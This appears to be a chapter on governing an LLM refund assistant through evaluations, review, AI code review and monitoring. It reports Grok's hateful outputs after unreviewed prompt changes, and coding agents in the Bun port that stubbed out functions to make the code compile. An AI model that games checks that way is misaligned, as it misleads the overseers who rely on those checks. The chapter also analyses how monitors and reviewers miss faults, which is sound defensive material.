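An evaluation is a repeatable test that scores the assistant on a fixed set of tasks. The shop might use 400 old claims whose correct outcomes it knows. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends freezing a compact set built from core tasks and past failures. The company would run it automatically whenever it changes the model, the prompt templates or the retrieval ranking, or makes a major update to the documents. It would compare the new answers with the old ones to find broken constraints, such as a new factual error or a weaker refusal, though the wording may differ.

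An overall score can hide a serious fault if results improve elsewhere. Suppose the old prompt gets 388 of the 400 claims right and the new one gets 386, a drop so small that a busy reviewer would probably dismiss it as noise and approve the change. In 40 of those claims, the customer did not say when the damage happened. The new prompt gets 30 of these right, down from 38, because the assistant has stopped asking. The score on the other 360 rises from 350 to 356 because honest customers no longer give up halfway through the assistant's questions.

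For this reason, researchers have proposed testing cases in groups. *CASPER* (2026) builds on a toxicity-detection case study by Ma and colleagues, who argued that a developer learns little from one failed case when the model's output varies from run to run, and that one overall score is too coarse. They favoured tracking "slices", groups of related cases on which the model should do uniformly well or uniformly badly. This only works if somebody thinks of the slice or has a tool that finds it. If the shop had not grouped together the customers who didn't say when the damage happened, the reviewer would have seen only the half-point drop.

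Prompt edits that look like obvious improvements often help one task and hurt another. In the experiments in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), well-intentioned additions had mixed effects on how well the model kept to a strict data format, cited retrieved documents and followed instructions. The paper also recommends a canary release after the evaluation, in which the company applies the change to 5–10% of traffic for 24 to 48 hours and watches error rates and user feedback. At the shop, 5% of traffic for one day would include about 100 refunds, of which one would be wrong on an ordinary day, so the release could reveal a severe failure but not a subtle decline.

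If the numbers get worse, the shop rolls back by putting the previous version live again. This restores the old prompt within minutes but doesn't recover lost money. It works only if the shop has kept the prompt, settings and model version together as one release, because the old prompt may behave differently with a newer model.

The two changes also affect each other. The reviewer of the prompt edit may have reasoned that a few extra wrong refunds would cost at most £100 each, but that stopped being true when a colleague approved the higher limit that afternoon. Testing each change separately against the morning's version would miss their combined effect, so the shop needs to test the version it is about to release, with both changes in it.

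### Changes that go around the reviewer

Review protects customers only if a change can't go live without it. In February 2025, users noticed that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, was blocking search results that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Nolan (2025) reported in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* that cofounder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had pushed an unapproved change to the prompt. According to The Decoder (2025), Babuschkin added that the employee had thought the change would help, and that xAI reversed it once users reported the problem.

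Three months later, a similar change had worse results. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, somebody altered the prompt of the Grok bot that replies to posts on the social network X. The bot began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. In a statement that VentureBeat reprinted, xAI said that the unauthorised change had directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic and had circumvented the company's existing code review process for prompts. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub so that the public could comment on every change, and to add checks so that employees couldn't modify the prompt without review. It also promised to set up a 24-hour monitoring team to respond to bad answers that automated systems missed.

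xAI did not explain how the change got past review, but it is easy to see how this could happen at a company that has a review process. At the shop, the refund tool's code might go through the full procedure while the system prompt sits on a settings page that any support manager can edit on the live product. Staff would have a rule requiring review, and a text box that worked without it. The remedy is to remove the text box. The live assistant should load only a version that carries a recorded approval from a second person, and no single employee's account should be able to override this. Urgent fixes still need a fast route, which should alert someone each time an employee uses it.

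### Grok in July 2025

On 8 July, less than two months after those promises, Grok praised Hitler on X and called itself "MechaHitler". In an explanation quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI said that an update to an "upstream code path" had gone live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time the night before and unexpectedly brought a set of obsolete instructions back into use. Three of them led Grok to match the hate speech in threads it was answering. They told it to be blunt and unafraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to "reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging".

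Few people who read the instruction about being engaging in a proposed change would worry about it. Even after the incident, xAI's engineers couldn't identify the lines that had caused the problem by reading the full text. They had to run ablations, removing lines one at a time or in groups and observing what changed.

It is unclear whether anybody reviewed the update. Even a careful reviewer could have missed the problem, because code review usually shows only the lines that a change adds or removes. The obsolete instructions were presumably already in the code, and the update changed whether the bot used them.

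xAI later gave a fuller defence to members of Congress, in a letter obtained by Jewish Insider. Lily Lim, the company's head of legal affairs, called the incident "a bug, plain and simple" and said it lay in the software connecting Grok to X, not in the underlying model. Lim also said xAI conducts extensive evaluations before any update to Grok. If so, either those evaluations did not cover this update or they did not include hateful threads of the kind that set the bot off. For a bot that replies to strangers on X, leaving out such threads would be a serious gap.

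Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, thought it credulous to blame the prompt, since a small prompt change can't push other companies' models into Nazism. His view is partly compatible with Lim's account, because the update may have triggered the behaviour in a model that was unusually easy to trigger. A sentence that is harmless with one model can be dangerous with another, so a reviewer's approval of a prompt holds only for the model her team tested it with.

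The July incident also tested xAI's promises from May, because the prompts it had published should have let outsiders spot the trouble. On 8 July, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported a new instruction to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased. Willison first guessed that this line and another about politically incorrect claims had caused the outburst, but xAI then blamed different lines. Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that one of these, about offending people, had never appeared in the published history. xAI was updating that history by hand, and the public had been reviewing a copy that did not match the prompt in use.

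The other promises are harder to check from outside. xAI says it observed the bad responses on the morning of 8 July, and that the update was live for 16 hours before it disabled the bot. The shutdown therefore came at about three in the afternoon, at least three hours after the company noticed the problem, regardless of what the monitoring team did. In the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), which Senator Hickenlooper's office published, lawmakers from both parties asked which checks xAI had put in place since May. Lim's letter, which answered a separate group of House members, said the company had deleted the instructions and added more testing before release.

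xAI published the corrected prompt after the incident, and deserves some credit for publishing prompts at all. Of the eight companies that the Future of Life Institute's *System Prompt Transparency* (2025) compared that November, only xAI and Anthropic did so. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* could therefore report that the revised prompt still encouraged politically incorrect claims, provided that empirical evidence supported them.

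The practice seems to have faded since. In autumn 2025, xAI's GitHub page showed that the prompts were last updated on 2 September, with 25 proposed changes and 46 reported issues still open. By July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the last update was from December 2025. The prompts may not have changed in that time, but in April 2026 Willison described Anthropic as the only major lab that publishes the prompts of its chat products. The institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, reports that its reviewers also found that xAI's safety framework names nobody with clear authority to make decisions and provides for no advisory, audit or oversight body. xAI did not answer the institute's survey.

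### Changes that reviewers approve and shouldn't

In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that it had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes, none of which bypassed the procedure.

The change of 4 March reduced the agent's default "reasoning effort", the amount of thinking the model does before it answers, from high to medium. At the high setting, the model sometimes thought for so long that the screen appeared frozen. Anthropic's tests showed that medium effort made the model slightly less intelligent and much faster on most tasks. The company accepted this trade-off, but users did not. Anthropic tried making the setting more visible, but most people stayed on the default, and it restored high effort on 7 April. A reviewer would have found no bug in this change. The tests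 had correctly measured the loss of intelligence, but the company misjudged how much its users would mind.

The caching bug went live on 26 March. As Claude works through a task, the product keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation and resends it with every request, so that the model has a record of why it made its earlier edits. Processing a long conversation from scratch takes a lot of computation, so Anthropic stores a processed copy, called a cache, and discards it after a period of inactivity. When a user returned after more than an hour, the cache was gone and the system had to process the whole conversation again. To reduce that work, Anthropic's engineers decided to delete the old reasoning once, when the user returned, and then continue as usual.

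Once a session had been idle for an hour, the code deleted all but the latest block of reasoning on every later turn instead of just once. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, even the reasoning for the current step disappeared. Claude kept working with less and less record of the reasons for its actions, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. The deletions also kept changing the conversation, so it no longer matched the cached copy. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits faster than expected.

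This bug passed multiple human and automated code reviews, as well as unit tests, which check one piece of code at a time, and end-to-end tests, which run the product as a user would. Automated verification and "dogfooding", in which employees use their own product, also missed it. This was partly because the bug appeared only in sessions that had sat idle for an hour, which few tests would cover. It also arose from the interaction between Claude Code's handling of the conversation, Anthropic's programming interface and the model's extended thinking, so someone reading the change in one of them could find each line reasonable. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce, and one of them suppressed it in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the version that customers had. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on 10 April.

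Anthropic added the prompt line on 16 April with a new model, Claude Opus 4.7. The model tends to be wordy, so the line instructed it to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 unless the task needed more. Anthropic tested the line internally for several weeks, and the evaluations it ran showed no decline. While investigating the complaints, the company removed prompt lines one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.7 and its predecessor, Opus 4.6. Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

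Reviewers can't see a loss of a few per cent by reading, and users can't easily describe it, but it can still be large. If a prompt edit at the shop lowered the share of correct refunds from 99% to 96%, the assistant would pay 80 wrong refunds a day instead of 20.

Each change affected a different share of Claude Code's traffic on a different schedule, so together they looked like a general decline. Anthropic began investigating user reports in early March but at first couldn't distinguish them from ordinary complaints, and neither its evaluations nor its employees' use reproduced the problems. Anthropic credits users who sent specific, reproducible examples with making the fixes possible.

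Anthropic then back-tested its automated review tool by running it on past changes already known to contain the caching bug. With access to all the code repositories needed to understand the change, the tool found the bug using Opus 4.7 but not using Opus 4.6.

This is encouraging evidence for AI review, but it comes from one bug. The people running the test already knew which changes were faulty and which repositories mattered, and Anthropic doesn't report how many false alarms the tool raised. It also doesn't report how Opus 4.7 did without the extra repositories, so we can't separate the benefit of a better model from the benefit of seeing more code. Anthropic is letting its review tool read additional repositories. Human reviewers would presumably benefit from this too, since seeing only one side of a connection between systems limits them as much as it limits a program.

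The other remedies also address the ways the checks failed. More employees will use the exact version customers have, because internal experiments had obscured the caching bug. Every change to Claude Code's system prompt will go through a broad set of evaluations on each model, with continued tests of what individual lines do, and new tools will make prompt changes easier to review and audit. Instructions written for one model should apply only to that model. Any change that might make the agent less intelligent will reach users gradually, after a waiting period. Most of these remedies improve testing rather than review. They will catch more problems but make releases slower. An evaluation still covers only what its designers included, and the length limit had already passed one set of evaluations.

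### What approval guarantees

The shop's first premise is that people review the pipeline's logic. This can be true and still imply very little about how the pipeline will handle the next refund.

Approval gives the strongest assurance about limits enforced by ordinary code. Once the reviewer has checked the refund tool, the shop can be confident that the assistant won't refund £5,000 for a kettle, however cleverly a fraudster words the message. The reviewer doesn't need to predict what the model will request, because the tool will reject any refund above the limit. This holds only if the approved code is the code that runs and there is no other way to reach the payment provider. xAI's incidents show that companies can't take such conditions for granted.

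Approval of a prompt shows only that a second person found the wording sensible and consistent with policy. Review can catch a plainly wrong instruction, such as one that tells the assistant to refund everything, and it makes somebody answerable for the wording. Testing is needed to find out whether the model will follow the instruction and what else it will do differently as a result. An evaluation with 386 correct answers out of 400 supports an estimate of accuracy on similar claims, but it does not guarantee a correct answer on the next one.

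The shop can therefore make code review more useful by moving some rules from the prompt into code. At present, the rule that customers must claim within 30 days of delivery is only an instruction to the model, so the shop has to run an evaluation to estimate how reliably it is followed. If the refund tool compared the two dates itself, a reviewer could check that the rule was enforced by reading the code. The shop would lose some flexibility, since the tool would also refuse a customer who had spent those weeks in hospital, and staff would have to handle such cases. Other rules can't be moved because they depend on judgment. For example, the model would still have to judge whether a lid was already cracked when the parcel arrived, and a reviewer can't check that judgment by reading code.

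The assistant's behaviour can also change when nobody at the shop has proposed a change. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports a small manual trial in which researchers gave the same programming tasks to several versions of Claude. One version answered in JavaScript where the task called for Python, and others failed tasks involving structured data. A database function passed every test with Claude Sonnet 4 but failed a test for safe encoding the next day. The researchers suspected a silent change in the supplier's infrastructure, though ordinary variation between runs could also explain a single failure.

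A company that reviews every change to its own text would have had nothing to review that day. It could ask its supplier for a fixed model version and run the 400 old claims every night as well as before each release, which would at least give it a chance of noticing the change. But the pipeline would no longer have behaved as it did when the engineer who last approved it tested it.

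## Reviewing code that AI has written

Suppose the shop gives its engineers a coding agent, and changes to the refund assistant grow from five a week of 100 lines each to 25 a week of 300 lines each. If the engineer who reviews them reads carefully at 400 lines an hour, an assumed pace, her reviewing grows from an hour and a quarter a week to nearly 19 hours. She has so far been able to ask a colleague why a line is there, but with the agent, the colleague who submits a change may know little more about it than she does.

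### More code and less explanation

AI increases the volume of code to review, though the increase may not last at every project. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) cites research on 806 open-source projects that adopted the coding agent Cursor. These projects added 281% more lines in the first month, but the gain faded after two months. The paper also cites telemetry from more than 10,000 developers, in which teams that used AI heavily spent 91% more time reviewing each change. Studies conflict on whether agents submit larger or smaller changes than people do.

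*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) samples blog posts, articles and Reddit threads to learn how developers think AI affects review. One recurring complaint is that AI-written code looks clean and conventional, so reviewers relax. Another is that no person decided why the code should work as it does, so reviewers have to work out what it was meant to do before they can check it. These are opinions, and people who write about AI online are often early adopters or sellers of tools.

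An experiment by Singh and colleagues, described in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), supports part of the first complaint. When 385 developers decided whether to accept a revision to some code, they accepted more incorrect revisions if the code was more complex. Telling them that AI had written the code made no detectable difference. Yet when Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners, 61.1% said they required more evidence for AI-written changes, and 43.9% said they would block one if doubts remained, compared with 19.4% for a human-written change. Developers may review AI code less strictly than they say they do.

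Asking the developer who prompted the agent helps only if she understands the code it wrote. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026), 35 students, academics and professional developers each wrote one short Java program themselves and another with a chatbot, then looked for faults the researchers had planted in both. On average, they finished 20% faster on the code they had written themselves and found 11% more of the faults. Those who relied heavily on the chatbot and engaged little with the task understood significantly less.

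The gap may be wider with agents, which do more of the work. Oertel and colleagues cite an experiment by Balepur and colleagues in which 54 students built a website. Those who used a coding agent did much worse on questions about their own code than those who used a chatbot. One participant in *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025) passed all 13 tests of a programming task with GitHub's Copilot but scored 5 out of 13 on understanding the code. But an experiment with 21 people found no major difference in comprehension. All of these tasks were short, and a developer who works with the same code for months has more chances to learn it.

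### How much review the code gets

Most public evidence comes from pull requests on GitHub, which are proposed changes that a project can accept ("merge") or reject. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that AI agents submitted to popular projects. Of these, 61.4% had no recorded review, and a person took part in reviewing only 15.9%.

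Much of this apparent collapse in human review reflects which projects use agents. In projects that received pull requests from both agents and humans, people took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agents' and 30.8% of the humans'. The form of the review did change, with about a quarter of the human comments on agents' work being instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix a failing test. A maintainer can also read a change without commenting, which GitHub's records would not show.

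Agarwal and colleagues found that in mid-2025, more than half of merged agent pull requests had no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, roughly the same as for human-written ones. However, for 40.1% of agent pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had invoked the agent. Whether agents' code gets independent review more or less often than human code depends on whether that developer counts as a reviewer or as the author. The shop should count her as the author, since she asked for the change and wants it released.

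Reviewers can check each change less closely as they do more reviews. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tracked 11,429 reviews of agents' code by 400 repeat reviewers over seven months. Between each person's earlier and later reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% from the first tenth of their reviews to the last. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects did not rise. The typical wait for a review also grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which suggests a longer queue. The changes in approvals and comments look like the complacency that researchers have found in other people who monitor automation, but the agents may have improved instead. The study did not directly measure code quality.

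The evidence on review effort is also mixed. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations in 300 projects and found that people exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments over AI-written code than over human-written code. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that projects merged agents' pull requests faster on average than human ones, perhaps because the agents' changes were narrower.

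AI-written code contains faults for reviewers to find, even when it passes its tests. The SWE-bench Verified benchmark tests AI agents' fixes for real problems from GitHub. Shen and colleagues counted 14,446 passing fixes from 39 agents, of which a stricter set of tests rejected 2,682 (18.6%). Some of these rejections are unfair, because the stricter tests can require details that were not in the original problem description.

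### The Bun port

Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript outside a web browser. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Anthropic's Claude to translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that the original had 535,496 lines, excluding comments, and that the translation took 11 days with one engineer supervising. As many as 64 copies of Claude worked at once.

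At 400 lines an hour, one careful reading of the original would take about 1,340 hours, or 33 working weeks. The port added 1,009,272 lines, which would take about 2,520 hours, more than a working year. Nobody attempted to read them all within the 11 days, which would have required one person to read 3,800 lines an hour without sleeping.

Sumner relied on other checks. The Rust compiler, which rejects programs with certain kinds of memory error, initially reported about 16,000 errors for the agents to fix. Two more copies of Claude reviewed each change. They saw the new code but not the reasoning behind it, and Sumner told them to assume the code was wrong. In one case they caught code that compiled but would have freed the same memory twice.

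The most important check was Bun's existing test suite. The suite was written in a third language, so it could test both the old and new versions. It made more than a million checks on each of three operating systems, and Sumner confirmed that the tests were running and that nobody had skipped or deleted any. He also read much of the new code beside the old. When he saw a recurring fault, he changed the agents' instructions instead of fixing the code by hand. For example, some agents had replaced functions with empty stand-ins to make them compile, so he told the reviewers to reject elaborate excuses for workarounds.

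The port introduced 19 known regressions, things that had worked before the port and broke because of it, and the team has fixed them all. In one, a line that checked an assumption also performed a step the feature needed. Zig runs such a line in every version of the program, but Rust removes the equivalent line from the version that users receive, so the feature worked for developers and failed for some users. The two lines look almost the same, so a human reviewer could easily have missed the difference too.

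Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and had early access to the model, so this is an insider's account of a success, though it lists the regressions in detail. The larger limitation is that a port has an unusually clear standard of correctness, because the new program should do what the old one did. If the shop's agent writes a new rule for partial refunds, reviewers have no old program to compare it with.

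### Smaller changes, better tests and senior sign-off

One response is to limit the size of each change. The experiment with 385 developers indirectly supports this, since they accepted more wrong code when it was complex. Respondents to the survey by Rahman and colleagues also named a limited change size as a reason to trust AI-written work. But reviewers still have to read all 7,500 lines after a change is split into smaller pieces, and splitting it can hide faults in how the pieces work together, as with the caching bug in Claude Code.

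Another approach is to review the specification and the tests, and use them to check the code. Eisele (2026), in *Code Review After Code Gets Cheap*, argues that work with agents needs enough specification to make correctness checkable. This worked well for Bun, which already had thorough tests. When tests are weaker, faulty code can pass, as with the 18.6% of benchmark fixes that passed one set of tests and failed another. Tests are weaker still if the agent writes them along with the code. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) cites research in which AI-written test suites mirrored the errors of the model that produced them. An agent that misunderstands the 30-day rule may make the same mistake in both the code and the test, so the test will pass.

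Agarwal and colleagues found that many developers favour extra scrutiny for risky files, such as those that handle security or payments, with automated checks for the rest, but the study did not test this approach. It focuses attention where mistakes would do the most harm, provided that somebody knows which files those are. At the shop, anyone would class the refund tool as risky, but they might overlook the code that fetches orders, which would contain the faulty fallback for missing delivery dates.

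The case for senior sign-off also rests mostly on opinion. Its supporters argue that people review more carefully when they are personally accountable for the result, and an experienced engineer may spot a risk that tests don't cover. Yet some developers in the same sample complained that senior engineers approve conventional-looking code without checking it closely. One senior engineer signing off the work of five teams like the shop's would also have 125 changes a week, which would take almost 42 hours at 20 minutes each. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers so that nobody approves too many agent changes, which is hard to do if only one person is senior enough.

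### When AI reviews AI

AI review is the only one of these responses that grows as fast as the code. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) found 248,641 agent-written pull requests that had received an AI review. In 84% of them, the same product wrote and reviewed the code.

To test such reviews, Shen and colleagues had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 agent-written fixes to Django, a framework for building websites. All 90 had passed the benchmark's tests, but 55 were wrong by the researchers' stricter standard. The models could run the code and write their own tests. The largest, Opus, accepted 67% of the wrong fixes at low effort and 45% at high effort, and no model did better at any setting. The reviewers rejected correct fixes less often, about 9% of the time across all models and settings. An Opus review cost about nine cents on average, so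 the shop could afford one for every change, but it would be unwise to let that review replace a person.

The 45% figure may be too harsh. For 32 of the 55 wrong fixes, the original problem may not have required the behaviour that the fix lacked. The sample also left out every fix that had failed the ordinary tests, and those might have been easier to catch. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) describes a benchmark of hardware designs in which AI reviewers missed far less. Eleven of the 12 models missed at most 3.5% of the faulty designs, but the models also rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones. People soon learn to ignore a reviewer that rejects half of all good changes. Zhong and colleagues found that developers on GitHub adopted 16.6% of AI reviewers' suggestions, compared with 56.5% of those from people.

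An AI author and an AI reviewer may also make the same mistakes. Suppose two AI reviewers each miss 45 of 100 faulty changes. If their misses are independent, about 20 faulty changes get past both. If they miss exactly the same ones, 45 get through and the second review adds nothing. The actual number is probably between 20 and 45. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) cites an analysis by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 models. On one set of mostly multiple-choice tests, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so this problem may not fade as models improve.

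Using a different model to review the code helps in some cases. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and documentation that Claude had written. Two reviews by Claude caught 42.7% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by another company's model caught 56.7%. But two reviews by the strongest outside model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one.

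Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, found that the quality of the reviewer matters a great deal. They had two models solve 116 programming problems and then review and correct the solutions without running them:

| Author | No review | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% correct | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% correct | 89.7% | 84.5% |

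GPT-5.5 benefited from reviewing its own work, so a review can help even when the same model wrote the code. But when it reviewed the stronger model's solutions, it repaired three and broke 13. A company that wants a second opinion should therefore choose a reviewer at least as capable as the model that wrote the code, let it comment but not edit, and test it on old changes with known faults. Anthropic ran a small test of this kind when it tried its own review tool on the caching bug.

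### Should a person read every line?

Some developers hold that a person should still read every line before release. Agarwal and colleagues quote a developer who describes the alternative, which is to check only what the software does: "We are not reviewing the recipe. We are tasting the dish." Tests cover only what somebody thought to test, while a reader can notice a problem that nobody anticipated. A team also learns its own system by reading the code. If the assistant starts paying the wrong customers, an engineer who has only seen test results will be slow to find the fault.

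Others think people should review what the code is meant to do, the tests that define success and the evidence that the code passed them. They argue that nobody can carefully read thousands of lines a day, so a rule requiring it leads reviewers to skim and leaves a record of approvals that mean little. People also miss a lot when they do read the code, as the caching bug showed. On this view, an hour spent considering whether the 30-day rule should apply to customers in hospital is worth more than an hour checking how the code stores a date.

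Whether engineers need to read all the code depends largely on whether the team has a standard of correctness that the coding agent did not write. Bun had one, and reading a million lines would have added little for the time required. Most new features have no such standard, so their tests deserve less trust. The main weakness of reading everything is the volume of code, because the 19 hours a week at the shop would rise again with the next, faster agent. Reviewing only intent and evidence leaves engineers understanding less of the system. This problem has no good solution yet, though a team could reduce the loss by having engineers regularly explain or repair parts of the system without help.

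For the refund assistant, both sides should agree that a person must read some parts line by line:

- **The refund tool**, including its spending limit and its access to the payment provider. A single wrong line could cost the shop money on every claim.
- **Code that supplies the facts it relies on**, such as the delivery date and the price paid.
- **The system prompt**, which is short enough to read in full whenever it changes.
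- **The release rules and the coding agent's own permissions.** An agent that could edit these could remove the need for approval.
- **The logging calls.** If one disappears, the assistant still works and no customer complains.
- **The tests and the correct outcomes of the 400 old claims.** Anyone who relies on evidence instead of reading the code has to know that the evidence is sound.

Changes to the layout of the chat window or the wording of delivery updates need only tests and an AI review. If the parts on the list account for 500 of the 7,500 lines that change each week, the engineer is back to an hour and a quarter of careful reading. She should decide what belongs on the list herself, because an agent that classified its own changes could misclassify an important one.

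## Monitoring how the system behaves in use

The engineer's code review ends when a change goes live. Customers then send the assistant messages that she did not anticipate and the test set did not include. Behaviour monitoring measures how the assistant responds.

Behaviour monitoring is different from the uptime monitoring that most companies with a website already do. Uptime monitoring measures whether the service is running, how quickly it replies and how often it crashes, so an assistant that paid every claim within two seconds, including the fraudulent ones, would score well. An evaluation before release measures behaviour, but only on old claims whose right outcomes the shop already knows. After release, customers bring new kinds of claim, and somebody has to look into them to find the right outcome.

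### Six categories and the obstacles to all of them

Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, count any measurement of an AI system as monitoring once the system is in at least partial use, so even a canary release qualifies. They sort the work into six categories:

| Category | Question | Example at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Share of refunds that follow the policy |
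| Operational | Is the service consistent? | Reply times and failed connections to the payment provider |
| Human factors | Is the output good, and is the system transparent to people? | Whether customers understand why the assistant refused them |
| Security | Is it safe from attack and misuse? | Messages that try to trick the assistant into paying |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and other rules? | Whether refusals respect consumer law |
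| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Whether some groups of customers fare worse than others |

A company that tells customers it monitors its AI may be doing the work in only one of these rows.

The report, also known as NIST AI 800-4, comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Staff there held three online workshops in April and May 2025, one with 33 experts from federal agencies, one with 26 outside experts and one with 157 people. They sorted the participants' statements, and excerpts from 87 papers, by theme. The report is a useful catalogue of what practitioners found difficult, but it doesn't measure how common or serious each difficulty is, and all of its material dates from before July 2025.

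Participants said it was often unclear what to monitor and what to do when a measurement looked odd. Companies also lacked baselines and reliable records of the right answers. Rao and colleagues cite Dolin and colleagues, who found that the right answers are often late, expensive or unavailable once a system is in use. The shop may never learn that a refund was wrong, or may learn it only three weeks later, when the kettle comes back in perfect condition.

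Human review is hard to scale because the work grows in proportion to the number of users. Reading just 1% of the shop's conversations would mean reading 500 a day, which would take more than eight hours at a minute each.

Staff who read conversations to monitor the system would see whatever customers had written about their health, money or families. The more detail an analyst can see, the more she learns about individuals. Chan and colleagues warn that timestamps and details of activity can help to identify a user even without a name. Tools that show staff only summaries of many conversations reduce this conflict between monitoring and privacy but don't remove it.

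### From a signal to a rollback

Suppose a prompt edit goes live on a Monday and the assistant starts paying 60 claims a day that it should refuse. Wrong refunds rise from 20 a day to 80. The shop has six signals that might reveal the fault:

| Signal | What it can show | What happens after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints | Customers whom the assistant refused, confused or offended | Nothing, because people rarely complain about money they weren't owed |
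| Overrides | Decisions that staff reversed | Little, because staff see only the claims that the assistant passes on |
| Refusals | The assistant turning away more or fewer claims | A fall of 60 a day, which could also mean that more claims are valid |
| Tool errors | Requests that the refund tool rejected | Nothing, because each refund is within the limit |
| Refund rate | Large changes in how much the assistant pays out | A rise from 2,000 a day to 2,060 |
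| Scores from an AI grader | Refunds that seem to break the policy | A clear rise in failures, if the grader can see the order |

The rise in refunds looks like normal daily variation. Even if customers never changed their habits, chance would move the daily total by up to about 90 either way on most days, and a sale or a public holiday would move it much further. The shop therefore needs a baseline, such as eight normal weeks split by day of the week, and a threshold for how far a number may differ from the baseline before somebody investigates. Gaube and colleagues include this kind of comparison in their definition of monitoring, which is observing a system's behaviour against benchmarks such as performance thresholds, legal standards or professional norms.

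Splitting the total makes some faults much easier to see. If all 60 extra refunds were for kettles, which normally account for 40 a day, the kettle count would jump to 100. But every extra count is another chance of a false alarm. If the shop tracked 200 product categories and raised an alarm whenever a category's daily count fell in its most unusual 5%, it would get about ten alarms on a normal day.

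An alarm shows only that a number has changed. To find out why, an analyst reads a sample of the kettle conversations alongside the order records. She may find that the assistant has stopped asking when the damage happened, which is a fault in the pipeline. Or she may find that a supplier shipped a batch of kettles with cracked lids, in which case the assistant is right to pay and a rollback would not help.

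Someone then has to decide whether to restore the old prompt, send all kettle claims to staff, lower the refund limit or do nothing. After a rollback, the analyst checks whether the count returns to its baseline. If it stays high, something other than the new prompt caused the rise.

### How many conversations someone has to read

Staff should look for what is going wrong by reading the conversations that a customer complained about or a program flagged. They also need to read a random sample to find out how often things go wrong, because complaints and flags miss every failure that went unnoticed.

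Suppose that in one conversation in 1,000, the assistant reveals part of another customer's order. That is 50 failures a day. If failures occur at rate p, the chance that one random conversation contains none is 1 − p, and the chance that n random conversations contain none is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. For a reader to see at least one failure with confidence c, that second chance must be no more than 1 − c, which gives:

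n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p)

With p at 0.1% and c at 95%, n is about 3,000 conversations, or 50 hours of reading at a minute each. This assumes the reader recognises every failure she sees. If she notices only 60% of them, she needs to read about 5,000 conversations.

Even then, she would know little about the failure rate. One failure in 3,000 conversations is consistent with a true rate anywhere from one in 540 to one in 120,000. If she found none, she could be 95% confident that the rate was below 0.1%, which still allows almost 50 failures a day.

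Reading a random sample works better for common failures. About 1% of the assistant's refunds are wrong, so a random sample of 300 would very probably include at least one wrong refund. An analyst who checked 50 a day would normally find three or four wrong ones in a week, and about 14 in the week after the faulty prompt edit. The analyst could notice that increase with less than six hours' work, but by the end of that week the assistant would have paid 420 extra wrong refunds.

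A program can check every conversation for rare failures and raise an alarm when it detects one. Suppose it catches 95% of real failures (its sensitivity) and correctly ignores 99% of harmless conversations (its specificity). It catches about 47 of the day's 50 failures, but it also wrongly flags 1% of the 49,950 harmless conversations, which is about 500. Only 9% of its roughly 547 alarms are right.

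Catching every failure would barely change that percentage, because the false alarms all come from harmless conversations. Raising the specificity to 99.9% would cut false alarms to about 50, and nearly half of all alarms would then be right. So the shop should reduce false alarms first. The 99% detector still helps a lot, since a reader finds a real failure in about one alarm in 12 instead of one conversation in 1,000. But reading the alarms takes nine hours a day, and someone who keeps opening harmless conversations may start to skim, as the people who approved Claude Code's commands did.

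### Calibrating an AI grader

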